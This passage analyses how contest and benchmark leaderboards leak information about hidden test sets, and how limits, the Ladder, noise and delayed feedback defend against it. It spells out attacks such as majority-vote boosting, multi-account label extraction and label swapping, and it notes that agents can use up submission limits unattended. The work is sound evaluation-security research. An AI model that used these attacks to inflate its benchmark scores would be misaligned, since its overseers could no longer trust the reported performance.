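The 850 candidates do not increase $k$ if the contestant chose among them using only the training data. That choice would have been the same whichever customers Kaggle had put in the hidden set, so the final entry counts as fixed in advance and $k$ is 1. The contestant may have overfitted the training data, but this would show up in the hidden score. If the contestant had submitted all 850 models and used their public scores to combine them, $k$ would be 850. A cap of five submissions a day would have prevented this, because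 it allows only 155 in March.

Organizers often encourage entrants to work this way. Under ARC Prize's instructions, entrants can run a program on all the practice games in seconds, and only a separate click on Kaggle uses up one of the day's submissions. When Motoki complained on the DrivenData forum about a limit of three submissions every seven days, the organizers answered that local runs were unlimited and that the limit was meant to prevent overfitting to the leaderboard.

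The same thread shows how a strict limit hurts honest entrants. One had beaten the benchmark by about 10% on local data but scored slightly below it on the leaderboard, and had few submissions left to find out why. Another pointed out that people who joined in the last few weeks could hardly test their models. An organizer who sets a low limit therefore has to supply practice data that resemble the hidden cases.

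A limit on the number of submissions also does not control how much each one reveals. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an extreme example in which the last digits of one answer encode the entire data set, so the second query can overfit completely. A count of correct answers on 10,000 cases cannot reveal that much, because it has only 10,001 possible values and so holds at most about 13 bits.

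Failed submissions should normally count toward the limit too, because an error message, like a running time, can reveal a property of a hidden input. Uncounted test runs on practice inputs help honest entrants fix packaging errors just as well, without revealing anything about the hidden inputs.

### Limits in current contests

Organizers choose very different limits. In the second phase of the neural-network contest described earlier, the daily limit per team fell from 50 submissions to 10, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. No team could then reach the total of 4,700 submissions possible under the launch rules. For the first week of the second phase, AIcrowd also didn't count up to 10 failed submissions a day toward the limit.

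Zindi, a contest platform that focuses on Africa, sets both a daily and a total submission limit for each contest, according to its *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines*. In June 2026, during a contest on finding fish ponds in satellite data, it lowered the limits from 10 a day and 300 in total to 5 a day and 100 in total. The contest's rules still showed the old limits when jonanakai (2026) asked about the lower ones in *Submission Limits*, and Zindi's staff confirmed that the lower limits applied.

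According to The Pokémon Company's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?*, a card-game contest hosted on Kaggle in summer 2026 allowed each team five submissions per day. The contest had no hidden test set to protect because it ranked programs by their matches against one another, but its cap is a useful comparison.

The next table applies each limit to the same imaginary 30-day contest with 10,000 yes-or-no labels that entrants can only guess. The last column is the gap one entrant could reach with Zheng's version of the boosting attack.

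| Limit | Submissions in 30 days | Possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a day (neural-network contest, first phase) | 1,500 | 12.1 |
| 10 a day (neural-network contest, second phase) | 300 | 5.5 |
| 10 a day, 300 in total (fish ponds, old limit) | 300 | 5.5 |
| 5 a day (card game on Kaggle) | 150 | 3.9 |
| 5 a day, 100 in total (fish ponds, new limit) | 100 | 3.2 |
| 3 every seven days (DrivenData contest) | about 13 | 1.1 |

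The two cuts in 2026 would help against agents that use every available submission, but neither AIcrowd nor Zindi gave a reason, so it is unclear whether agents prompted them. Other rules mention agents explicitly. ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, for a 2026 university contest on Kaggle, allows and expects coding agents, but requires entrants to check the output and disclose which tools they used. In the second phase of its contest, AIcrowd ran automated checks on every submission, sometimes followed by a review with an AI agent and then by a person. An entrant could receive a score before the review ended, and would still have the information from that score if the entry were later disqualified.

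Agents can now use up a daily submission limit unattended. In 2026 NVIDIA released a plugin that lets agents such as Claude Code compete in a Kaggle contest from start to finish, including making the submissions. It is safest to assume that every entrant will reach the limit.

### Several accounts and pooled scores

An entrant with $M$ accounts can make $M$ times as many submissions, which increases the possible gap by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$ while the gap is small. In the best-known case, the organizers of the ImageNet challenge found in 2015 that a team from Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had evaded a limit of two submissions a week. According to a statement by ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the submissions came within five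 days in March.

The organizers thought this gave the team two advantages. The team could pick the best of many similar solutions, which they thought would bring a small but possibly significant gain, and it could use test results to decide which methods to develop further. A rough calculation supports their view that the first gain is small. If any two of 200 models disagree on 2% of 50,000 images, luck raises the best score by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The second advantage is harder to measure and lasts longer, because later models build on what the team learned.

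The test server's page told entrants that they could make no more than two submissions per week, according to ImageNet's first notice about the case. The organizers asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months, including the other ImageNet tasks, because these shared some of the data. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologized for exceeding the limit and called it a mistake. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry and that he then denied breaking any rules.

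Extra accounts weaken scoring rules that depend on an entrant's history even more. The Ladder compares each score with the account's previous best, but a new account has none, so an entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng proves an error bound for the Ladder that grows as the cube root of $M\log k/n$, where $M$ is the number of accounts, $k$ the number of submissions and $n$ the number of test examples. The bound therefore grows much faster with the number of accounts than with the number of submissions.

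An entrant with two accounts can extract the labels from a leaderboard that shows exact ranks but no scores. In Zheng's example, the entrant submits a random list of labels from account A, then changes one label and submits the new list from account B. The ranks show which list is better. The entrant then changes another label in the better list and submits it from the account that is behind. The change was right if that account overtakes the other and wrong if it stays behind. Repeating this for each label takes about as many submissions as there are labels and ends with a perfect score.

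Most platforms ban second accounts, but enforcing the ban requires some check on identity. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a 2026 contest on predicting AI test results, requires teams to register by email and list every member's name, affiliation and platform accounts. Each person may join only one team, and teams cannot submit until the organizers approve their registration. These rules make false accounts take more work to create, but they would not catch someone who registers under a willing friend's name.

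Teams need similar rules, because several people can collect scores separately and then combine what they learn. The organizers of one medical imaging contest allowed two final submissions per user. Replying to saikiran.bonthu (2024) in *How many submissions are allowed in both the categories*, they admitted that they could not stop a team of $n$ people from making $2n$. AIcrowd avoids the problem by counting submissions per team. Zindi gives a team the same allowance as an individual and subtracts the submissions its members made before they joined. It also closes teams to new members five days before a contest ends, which makes it harder to pool results at the last minute.

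Separate teams can still cooperate in secret. DrivenData's *Code submission format* and Kaggle's standard rules, which HeroX reproduces for an older contest, forbid sharing code privately outside a team. Kaggle lets entrants share code on its forums if everyone can see it. Public sharing is fairer to other entrants, but it does not protect the hidden set, since anyone can build on the shared programs that scored well.

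In OpenAI's contest with open entries, more than 1,000 participants made about two submissions each, so a cap per team would have made little difference. The organizer should calculate $n$ from all teams' submissions combined when entries are open. If entries are secret, it is reasonable to allow for some collusion, because four teams that pool their scores can roughly double the gap one team could reach.

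### Delaying feedback

A cap of one submission a day slows entrants down, but they still see each score before they send the next entry. An organizer can instead collect submissions in batches and release all the scores of a batch together. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu et al., 2024) calls a sequence of queries $r$-round adaptive if it divides into $r$ batches and no query depends on answers from its own batch. On an ordinary leaderboard, $r$ can be as large as the number of submissions, $k$. In a twelve-week contest with weekly batches, $r$ is at most 12, however many submissions arrive.

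Delay brings a strong guarantee if the organizer scores each batch on new data. The organizer divides the hidden cases at random into $r$ slices and uses each slice for one batch. Entrants write their third batch knowing the scores from the first two slices, but those scores contain no information about the labels in the third. For the third slice their entries are therefore fixed in advance, and the ordinary union bound applies. With $n/r$ cases in each slice, the margin of error is

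$$\sqrt{\frac{r\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The error thus grows as $\sqrt{r\log k/n}$. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) proved the same rate for a method that does not need to know where one round ends and the next begins. With this method, a round adds to the error only when adaptivity has caused overfitting.

Scoring $r$ batches requires $r$ times as many cases as scoring fixed entries. For 10,000 submissions and an error of 1 point, four batches require 258,000 cases and twelve require 774,000. A single set used throughout would require 10.1 million cases to hold the boosting attack alone to 1 point. With only 100 submissions in twelve batches, slicing requires 498,000 cases, while a single set requires 101,000 to hold the attack to 1 point. Slicing is therefore most useful with a few large batches, which suit agents better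 than people.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods in two experiments. The first had two rounds, with 400 queries that measured how well each of 400 attributes predicted a label, followed by a final query that tested a classifier built from the answers. Splitting the data gave the lowest error on that final query. In the second, each of 400 queries depended on the earlier answers, and adding random noise to the answers worked best. Splitting the data into 400 slices would have left too few cases in each.

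*Making Progress Based on False Discoveries* (2022) proves that with large enough batches, the number of cases must grow with the number of rounds $r$, at least in proportion to $\sqrt{r}/\varepsilon^2$, whatever method is used. Slicing requires growth in proportion to $r$, so a method that needs fewer cases may exist.

Without new data, delay does not stop the boosting attack, because the attack needs feedback only once. In the original example, with 4,000 random lists and 4,000 labels, the vote scores 71% whether the organizer returns the scores after a second or after a month. If the organizer scores the lists on half of the labels and the vote on the other half, the vote scores about 50%. Splitting the labels this way widens the margin of error for the whole contest to 5.5 points, compared with 3.9 points for 4,000 fixed entries scored on the full set.

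The organizer must not reuse a slice for scoring, but can publish its labels as extra training data. Related cases, such as several recordings of one person, belong in the same slice, because otherwise participants could learn something about a later slice from scores on an earlier one.

An organizer who cannot afford new data for every batch can still gain something from delay by returning less information. Suppose the organizer names only the best submission in each batch and reports no scores. If an entrant sends $b$ submissions in each of $r$ batches, there are $b^r$ possible histories, and the earlier bound gives the final entry a margin of

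$$\sqrt{\frac{r\ln b+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For twelve batches of 100 submissions on 10,000 cases, the margin is 5.4 points. If the organizer returned one bit about each of the 1,200 submissions, it would be 20 points.

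## Rounding scores and reporting only clear improvements

An organizer can also reveal less about each submission, most simply by rounding the score. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt studied it, which hides almost nothing. With 4,000 cases, one more correct answer raises the accuracy by 0.00025, so five decimal places show the exact number of correct answers.

Much coarser rounding does not help either. Blum and Hardt prove that the boosting attack keeps its $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate as long as rounding changes no score by more than $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.58 points for 4,000 cases. The attack depends only on whether each random list was lucky or unlucky, and coarse rounding still reveals this for the luckiest lists.

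Suppose the contest rounds scores to the nearest of a set of values 1.58 points apart, one of which is 50%. The exact scores of random lists vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, so about two thirds of the lists are reported as scoring exactly 50%, and the entrant discards those. About 16% are reported as scoring more than 50%. These beat chance by 1.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.8 for the lists the entrant would keep if scores were exact. By the same normal approximation as before, a vote among them after 4,000 submissions scores 73%, slightly more than the 71% in the original example, because rounding removed lists that mostly added noise to the vote.

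Rounding scores to steps of 6 points would make nearly all 4,000 random lists show as 50%. It would also make most serious entries look alike, and an entrant who knows a few labels can get around it. If the entrant answers 6% of the cases correctly and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is 53%, on the boundary between two reported values. The entrant can then once again identify the lucky lists, because they are reported as 56% instead of 50%.

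### The Ladder

The Ladder withholds the scores of most submissions. The organizer chooses a step size $\eta$, such as 1 percentage point, and stores the best score reported to each entrant so far. An entrant's first submission always gets a score. For each later submission, the organizer does the following.

1. Compute the score on the hidden set.
2. If it exceeds the stored best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, report it and store it as the new best.
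3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

If the stored best is 80% and the step is 1 point, a submission that scores 81.3% gets the answer 81%. A submission that scores 80.9% gets the answer 80%, and so does one that scores 60%.

Blum and Hardt judge the rule by its leaderboard error. This is the largest difference, at any time in the contest, between the reported best score and the true accuracy of the best entry submitted so far. They prove that with a suitable step size the error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

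$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The proof counts the possible histories of feedback, as in the earlier bound. Each reported increase is at least $\eta$, and no score can exceed 100%, so the reported score can rise at most $1/\eta$ times. With a step of 1 point that is 100 rises, however many submissions the entrant makes. Anyone who knows which submissions caused the rises, and what the new scores were, can reconstruct everything the entrant saw. Each rise has at most $k$ possible positions and about $1/\eta$ possible values, so the logarithm of the number of histories is roughly

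$$\ln M \approx \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{k}{\eta}.$$

On an ordinary leaderboard this logarithm can grow in proportion to $k$. Under the Ladder, $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

Each history leads to one next entry, so the earlier bound applies with this value of $M$. The withheld gains and the rounding add an error of about $\eta$, which gives a total of

$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\eta)}{2\eta n}}.$$

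A smaller step reduces the first term but allows more histories, which increases the second. The two terms balance when $\eta^3$ is about $\ln(k/\eta)/n$, which gives the cube root.

Zheng found a slightly shorter way to describe a history and a simpler form of the rule, in which the organizer drops the separate test in step 2 and displays each entrant's best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. The displayed score then changes only when a new score beats it by half a step. Ranks must also come from the rounded scores, because exact ranks would allow the two-account attack described earlier. With a step of 0.01, entrants who score 0.644 and 0.636 both show as 0.64 and share a rank.

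The guarantee is weak for hidden sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 cases, 4,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Zheng's count gives an error of about 17 points, and even a million cases reduce it only to 2.6. Halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for entries fixed in advance. Zheng doubts that the Ladder justifies using so many cases, since an organizer with a million labeled cases might do better to let entrants train on them. The Ladder's advantage is that the number of submissions hardly affects the error. With 4,000 cases, going from 4,000 submissions to 100,000 raises it from about 17 points to about 20.

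### Setting the step from the data

An organizer has to choose the step before the contest, when it is hard to know how close the entries will be. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a parameter-free version based on a paired t-test, a standard test for whether two sets of matched measurements differ. The organizer compares the new submission with the entrant's previous best on each of the $n$ test cases, calculates the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and reports the new score only if it beats the old one by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$.

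Comparing entries case by case lowers the threshold when the entries are similar. In the earlier examples with 4,000 cases, the threshold is about 0.35 points for the two similar models and 1.1 points for the two unrelated lists. It therefore tends to fall as an entrant refines a good model.

The test is lenient, since a change that makes no real difference still passes by luck about 16% of the time. Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly heuristic, because entrants choose new submissions based on earlier scores and the test doesn't correct for being run many times. The cube-root guarantee covers only the version with a fixed step.

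Zheng found an attack on the parameter-free version. The entrant submits a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single 1 with a single 0 in each new submission. If both changes are right, the score rises by $2/n$. The differences are zero on every other case, so $s$ is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ and the threshold is about $1.4/n$. Two more correct answers are therefore enough to pass the test, however large the hidden set is, and the entrant can keep every swap that raises the score. Adding a fixed minimum step to the t-test would stop this.

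### Simulated attacks and a replayed contest

Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free Ladder against the boosting attack, using the same 4,000 public labels as their other simulation. The Ladder reveals nothing about most random lists, so they adapted the attack to vote only among the lists that had set a new record. The error in the vote's public score was no larger than luck alone would produce in the best of $k$ random lists. The ordinary leaderboard overfitted more, whether scores were rounded to five decimals or to 1.58 points.

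The attack fails because new best scores soon become rare. Among 4,000 random lists, only about nine on average beat all the earlier ones, and the threshold excludes some of those. A vote among so few lists raises the score only slightly.

Blum and Hardt then replayed Kaggle's Photo Quality contest, applying the same rule to the 1,785 submissions that Kaggle had successfully processed. The rankings barely changed. On the private leaderboard, the submissions in sixth and eighth place swapped positions within the top ten, and on the public leaderboard, the submissions in fifth through seventh place changed order. These changes were too small to matter. When they compared the leading public submission with each of the next nine on the private data, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple comparisons.

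The replay is good evidence that the Ladder would not have distorted the ranking. It provides little evidence about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because this contest had hardly any. The entrants had also written their submissions in response to Kaggle's ordinary scores, and might have worked differently if most of their submissions had returned no new score.

Allouah and Duchi obtained less reassuring results on four benchmarks for language models. Their attacker submits random rules for sending each question to one of two models, learns only about new records in the overall score, and then combines the rules by majority vote. They allowed 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other three benchmarks. In each trial they recorded the largest difference between the best score on the reused questions and on held-out ones. In the worst tenth of trials, this difference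 was at least 2.0 points on HELM Lite and 7.2 on LiveBench, with an average of 4.1 over the four benchmarks. The attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 76% of trials on LiveBench and fewer than 1% on HELM Lite.

Part of each difference is chance variation between two sets of questions. A Ladder with a large step would withhold many of these record scores, but reporting only records does not protect every benchmark.

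### What the Ladder leaves unanswered

Blum and Hardt's guarantee for the Ladder holds even beyond about $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions about the same $n$ cases, although two theoretical results from 2014 seem to rule out such a rule. The results, one by Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman and the other by Thomas Steinke and Ullman, show that under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about that many questions. For 4,000 cases, the limit is about 16 million questions.

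The hardness results don't apply to the Ladder because they concern methods that estimate the true accuracy of every submission, while the Ladder estimates only the best accuracy so far. Once an entrant has reached 80%, the Ladder can give the same response to every weaker submission. That response provides almost all the information a contest needs to rank its entrants, but it doesn't reveal how well mediocre submissions did, which an attacker needs to know.

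Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, shows that reporting only clear improvements gives partial protection. An entrant can still ask about a mediocre list by combining it with answers already known to be right, so that the combined entry sets a new record. Each such question raises the best reported score closer to 100%, so the entrant can ask only a limited number. Hardt proves that if a leaderboard tracks the best of $1/\alpha^2$ entries to within $\alpha/2$, an entrant can use it to answer $1/(3\alpha)$ arbitrary questions to within $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ equal to 1 percentage point, an entrant could use 10,000 submissions to get 33 answers, each accurate to within 1 point.

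This leads to an attack that works on both of Blum and Hardt's versions of the Ladder. The entrant needs a group of easy cases, and starts by answering them wrong on purpose and giving the hard cases random labels. In each later submission, the entrant gives the hard cases new random labels and corrects a few more of the easy answers, so the total keeps reaching new records and the Ladder keeps reporting scores. The entrant then takes a majority vote on the hard cases, as in the boosting attack.

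A large enough step limits how much an entrant can gain this way. Suppose 20% of 4,000 cases are easy and the step is 1 point. The entrant can get at most about 20 reports before the easy cases run out, and a vote among 20 lists adds only about 2 points to the overall score. On an ordinary leaderboard, a similar vote after 4,000 submissions can add nearly 30 points to the score of a list of coin flips.

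Hardt also proves that no rule can improve on the cube-root rate if the scores it reports stay close to the actual scores on the hidden set. To get a better rate, an organizer has to report scores that are slightly wrong.

### Adding noise

Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to the comparison between the new score and the stored best, and separate noise to any score the organizer reports. This reduces the leaderboard error from the order of $n^{-1/3}$ to the order of $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithms. For 10,000 cases, these terms are 4.6% and 2.5%.

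The proof relies on differential privacy, which means that replacing any single case would barely change the probabilities of the organizer's answers. An entrant can therefore learn little about any one case. A theorem by Raef Bassily and colleagues shows that this limits overfitting.

The improved rate has no practical value at ordinary sizes because the constants are large. With 10,000 cases, 4,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in Hardt's proof require an improvement of about 54 points before the organizer reports anything. Hardt says that he chose these settings to prove the theorem and that they may be poor choices in practice.

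His simulations suggest that much less noise is useful. When he ran the majority vote with noisy answers, most of the harm disappeared once the noise was three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score. For 4,000 cases, that is a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The noise makes it harder to tell lucky lists from unlucky ones, and by the normal approximation the attacker needs $1 + 3^2 = 10$ times as many submissions for the same gain. If the entrant gets an answer to every submission, a vote after 4,000 submissions would score about 60% instead of 79%. After 40,000 submissions it would be back at 79%, so an agent with no submission limit can make up for the noise. The noise also makes the leaderboard much less useful to honest entrants, who could not reliably tell which of two models is better when they are a point apart.

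An organizer who wants to answer every submission accurately, however entrants use the answers, needs more data as well as noise. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the best method Hardt describes has an error of order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithms, when $k$ is at most $n$. The number of cases therefore has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$, instead of with $k$ as on an ordinary leaderboard. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the required number of cases by about 10 instead of 100. Allouah and Duchi treat $\sqrt{k}$ as the true growth rate for answering $k$ adaptive questions at a fixed accuracy, so a cleverer use of noise would not lower it.

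The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses noise more sparingly. For each model, it compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout data. If the difference is within a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout data. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. An analyst whose models do not overfit can therefore test a very large number of them.

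This is hard to use when entrants submit lists of labels, because the organizer does not know how an entry performs on the training data. In a code competition, where entrants submit programs, the organizer could measure it. But many good models fit their training data far better than new data, so they would use up the budget quickly. Comparing scores on data the model was not trained on would work better, but the organizer would have to hide those data from entrants too.

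### Small hidden sets and extra accounts

The Ladder is especially vulnerable when the hidden set is small. Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, found an attack that severely overfits small sets. With 50 cases, one more correct answer raises the score by 2 points, so a Ladder with a step of 1 point reports the gain. An entrant can change one label at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and know every label after about 50 submissions.

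Neto and colleagues proposed a variant that reports a bootstrapped score, which is calculated on a new sample drawn from the hidden cases, with some cases repeated and others left out. For an entry near 50% accuracy on 50 cases, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 points, which hides the effect of changing a single label. Hardt considers this a helpful way to add noise but notes that the variant has no better guarantee than the Ladder.

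Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder, and by Zheng's bound ten of them roughly double the possible error. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. The organizer compares a new submission with the entry in first place, then second place and so on, until it clearly beats one of them. A new account then gains nothing by having no history. However, a team well below the leaders may improve its model considerably without seeing any change if the teams around it are close together.

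### Telling agents only whether they improved

In the separate runs mentioned earlier, Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further, to a single bit indicating whether the result had improved. Unlike the Ladder, this rule required no minimum gain and never reported a score.

On all eight datasets, agents that saw only yes-or-no answers did at least as well on the holdout data as agents that saw full scores, with three runs under each condition. Bertran and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly choosing between very different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. An agent making fine adjustments to an already strong model would probably benefit more from exact scores.

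With feedback this limited, the number of possible histories is small enough to give a useful guarantee. Bertran and colleagues fixed a budget of 50 submissions and 7 improvements before the runs began. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so a history that ends with the $j$-th improvement is determined by the positions of the other $j-1$ among the remaining 49 submissions. This gives

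$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$$

possible histories, which is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. They divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the seven improvements. With $n = 5{,}000$, the margin of error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j \cdot 7/0.05)}{2n}},$$

or 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

The margin can be smaller when accuracy is far from 50%, because such scores vary less by chance. On CIFAR-10, where the final accuracy was 94%, a sharper calculation reduced the margin from 4.7 points to 2.5 below the score and 2.0 above it. On ImageNet, with an accuracy of 66% and 25,000 validation cases, the same calculation made little difference and gave a margin of 2.0 points. Some intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which shows that the agents made real progress.

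These guarantees don't depend on the agent's intentions, so they would also hold for an agent told to win by any means. But they require the organizer to set both limits in advance and enforce them. Without the limit on improvements, an entrant could change one label at a time and learn from each answer whether the change was right. The agent must also have no other source of information about the hidden cases. A language model may have seen some of them during its original training, and Bertran and colleagues could not fully rule this out. For the ImageNet task, they banned pretrained models to remove one such source.

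In a contest, the hardest part of Bertran and colleagues' procedure to accept is the limit of seven improvements. The search ends at the seventh, and an honest team might reach it with several good ideas left to test. Raising this limit widens the margin faster than allowing more submissions, which widens it only slowly.

### Costs to honest entrants

Every rule of this kind leaves some real improvements unreported. In the earlier example of two similar models and 4,000 cases, the parameter-free Ladder requires a gain of 0.35 points. A model that is truly 0.35 points better has a 50% chance of getting a new score, and one that is 0.7 points better has an 84% chance.

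Small gains still add up, because the Ladder compares each submission with the last reported score. With a step of 1 point, an entrant who makes three improvements of 0.4 points each will normally see a new score after the third. But the entrant will not know which of the three changes helped, or whether one of them made the model worse. A broken submission also looks the same as a slightly weaker one. Practice data can provide much of this missing feedback, as it can when submissions are strictly limited.

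In close contests, a coarse step produces many ties. *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*, a blog post by an entrant in a contest on predicting which released prisoners would reoffend, reports that rankings often depended on the fourth decimal of the score, which was the average squared error of predicted probabilities. The entrant's team had adjusted its predictions to compete for a fairness prize. This worsened its score by only about 0.001 to 0.002, but without the adjustment it would have come third or fourth among small teams in the first round. A step of 0.01 would have hidden the whole difference. Entrants may find such ties frustrating, but if the hidden set is too small to separate two entries reliably, a ranking to the fourth decimal is partly due to chance.

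Not reporting small gains might also improve the submissions. Blum and Hardt wondered whether entrants would put more work into each submission if only clear improvements counted, but they left this to be tested in a live contest.

### Use in live contests

At least one contest has used a version of the Ladder. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* (Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to predict how strongly drug-like compounds bind to kinases, a family of enzymes. It was part of DREAM, a series of biomedical prediction contests. In Round 1b, each team could make one submission a day for 60 days, and the organizers used a modified form of Neto and colleagues' bootstrapped Ladder to prevent overfitting.

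For each new submission, the scoring program drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and compared the new predictions with the team's previous ones on each sample. It calculated a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the samples favored the new predictions, and returned a new score only if this factor was above 3. If the organizers calculated it in the usual DREAM way, as wins divided by losses, the new predictions had to win on more than three quarters of the samples, which is a little easier than passing Blum and Hardt's t-test.

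The organizers chose the winners in Round 2, on 394 new measurements with at most two submissions per team, instead of relying on this rule for the final result. Twenty teams entered both main rounds, and their predictions improved, but the improvement was not significant when measured against a fixed baseline model. Since all teams worked under the same rule, the contest can't show whether ordinary scores would have led to more overfitting.

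Another DREAM contest, on predicting outcomes for leukemia patients, added a simple form of noise to its scores. According to *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*, teams could test their predictions once a week for 12 weeks, and each week the organizers scored them on a different random selection of about 75 of the 100 test patients. The final evaluation used the same 100 patients, so any overfitting to the weekly scores would have carried over into the final scores.

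Leaving out a quarter of the patients adds little noise. If the contest had measured accuracy on yes-or-no outcomes, this noise would have had a third of the variance that a random list's score has by chance, so an attacker would have needed only a third more submissions for the same gain. With 12 submissions and outcomes that the entrant could only guess, the boosting attack could reach a gap of 10.9 points without the noise and 9.5 points with it. The limit of one submission per week protected the test set far more than the changing selection of patients did.

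## Reporting several scores per submission

Language-model benchmarks usually report a score for each task. Contests may also report separate scores for criteria such as accuracy and speed, or a result for each test case. These details help entrants see what to fix and users choose a model for their work. They also let an entrant learn more about the hidden cases from each submission.

Suppose an ordinary leaderboard reports exact scores on 10,000 yes-or-no cases, divided equally into ten tasks. An entrant who sees only the overall score can use Zheng's version of the boosting attack to reach a gap of 3.2 points with 100 submissions. If the leaderboard shows all ten task scores, the entrant can attack each task separately with the same 100 random lists. Each task has only 1,000 cases, so the gap rises to 10 points. In general, reporting $d$ task scores helps this attacker as much as allowing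 $d$ times as many submissions. If every case has its own score, a single submission reveals every label.

### More submissions can be best at something

The Ladder limits this kind of attack because only about nine of 4,000 random lists set a new record. With several criteria, an organizer could try to extend the idea with dominance. One submission dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of submissions that no other submission dominates. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a method for finding this frontier across task categories in arenas, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

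The organizer could release a submission's scores only if no earlier submission dominates it, but this rule hides much less than the Ladder does. If a random list's scores on the different criteria are independent, about 40 of the 4,000 lists will get feedback with two criteria, 575 with five and 2,850 with ten. The entrant can use all the lists that get feedback in a majority vote.

Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that reveals even less. Each user chooses how much weight to give each criterion, and the organizer reports only the best weighted score so far. They use frontier capacity to measure how much such a leaderboard can leak. Frontier capacity is the length of the longest sequence of submissions in which each new one can beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some choice of weights. Their example has two criteria, and lower scores are better.

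| Submission | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | Criterion 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

B beats A by 0.1 under equal weights. C then beats both by at least 0.3 if only criterion 2 counts. All three therefore belong to one sequence with a margin of 0.1, although C would not have set a record under equal weights.

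Written as a formula, submission $t$ with scores $b_t$ extends the sequence if there are weights $w_t$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

$$w_t\cdot b_s - w_t\cdot b_t \ge \gamma \quad\text{for every earlier submission } s,$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin. With one fixed set of weights, a sequence with a margin of 0.1 can have at most 11 members, because the best score can improve by 0.1 only ten times. If users can choose any weights, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 submissions with 36 criteria and a margin of about 2 points. A single score would allow at most 47 at that margin.

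### How much data several criteria require

Allouah and Duchi ask how many hidden cases the organizer needs to keep every reported best score close to the truth, using the best possible reporting rule. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria $d$, this number grows like $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. As $d$ increases, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with $d$ until it reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$, which happens once $d$ exceeds some constant times $\log k$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten.

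The proof shows how an entrant can use such a leaderboard to learn about the hidden cases. The entrant prepares a sequence of submissions that can each become best under different weights. To find out whether a random list was lucky, the entrant builds the next submission so that the list's luck shifts that submission's scores slightly, but not enough to affect which submission is best. The leaderboard then reports the new submission's score as the best, and the entrant can calculate the list's luck from it. On a single-score leaderboard, each such test uses up some of the room for improvement, but with many criteria a new set of weights allows a new record.

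Allouah and Duchi prove that the $\sqrt{k}$ requirement remains even if the organizer hides the scores and names only the best submission under the requested weights. An entrant can still estimate an unknown quantity by submitting two entries with nearly the same scores, one containing that quantity and the other a known threshold. The winner shows which is larger, and repeating the comparison with new thresholds narrows the range of possible values.

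The theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies $\log k$, so organizers can't use it to decide whether five or fifty criteria are too many. Allouah and Duchi also simulated the attack with 2,000 hidden cases and 4,096 submissions. Among the numbers of criteria they tested, 36 was the smallest that let the attacker learn about all 4,095 random predictors. With 36 criteria, the error in the reported best scores was more than four times the error under one fixed set of weights, comparing the worst tenth of runs in each case.

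An organizer can reduce the leak by letting users rank submissions on only one criterion at a time. The capacity is then $1 + d\lfloor 1/\gamma\rfloor$, which grows in proportion to the number of criteria instead of exponentially. For ten criteria and a margin of 1 point, it is 1,001. The organizer could do this by running a separate Ladder for each criterion, but users who care about a combination of criteria would then have no reliable ranking for it.

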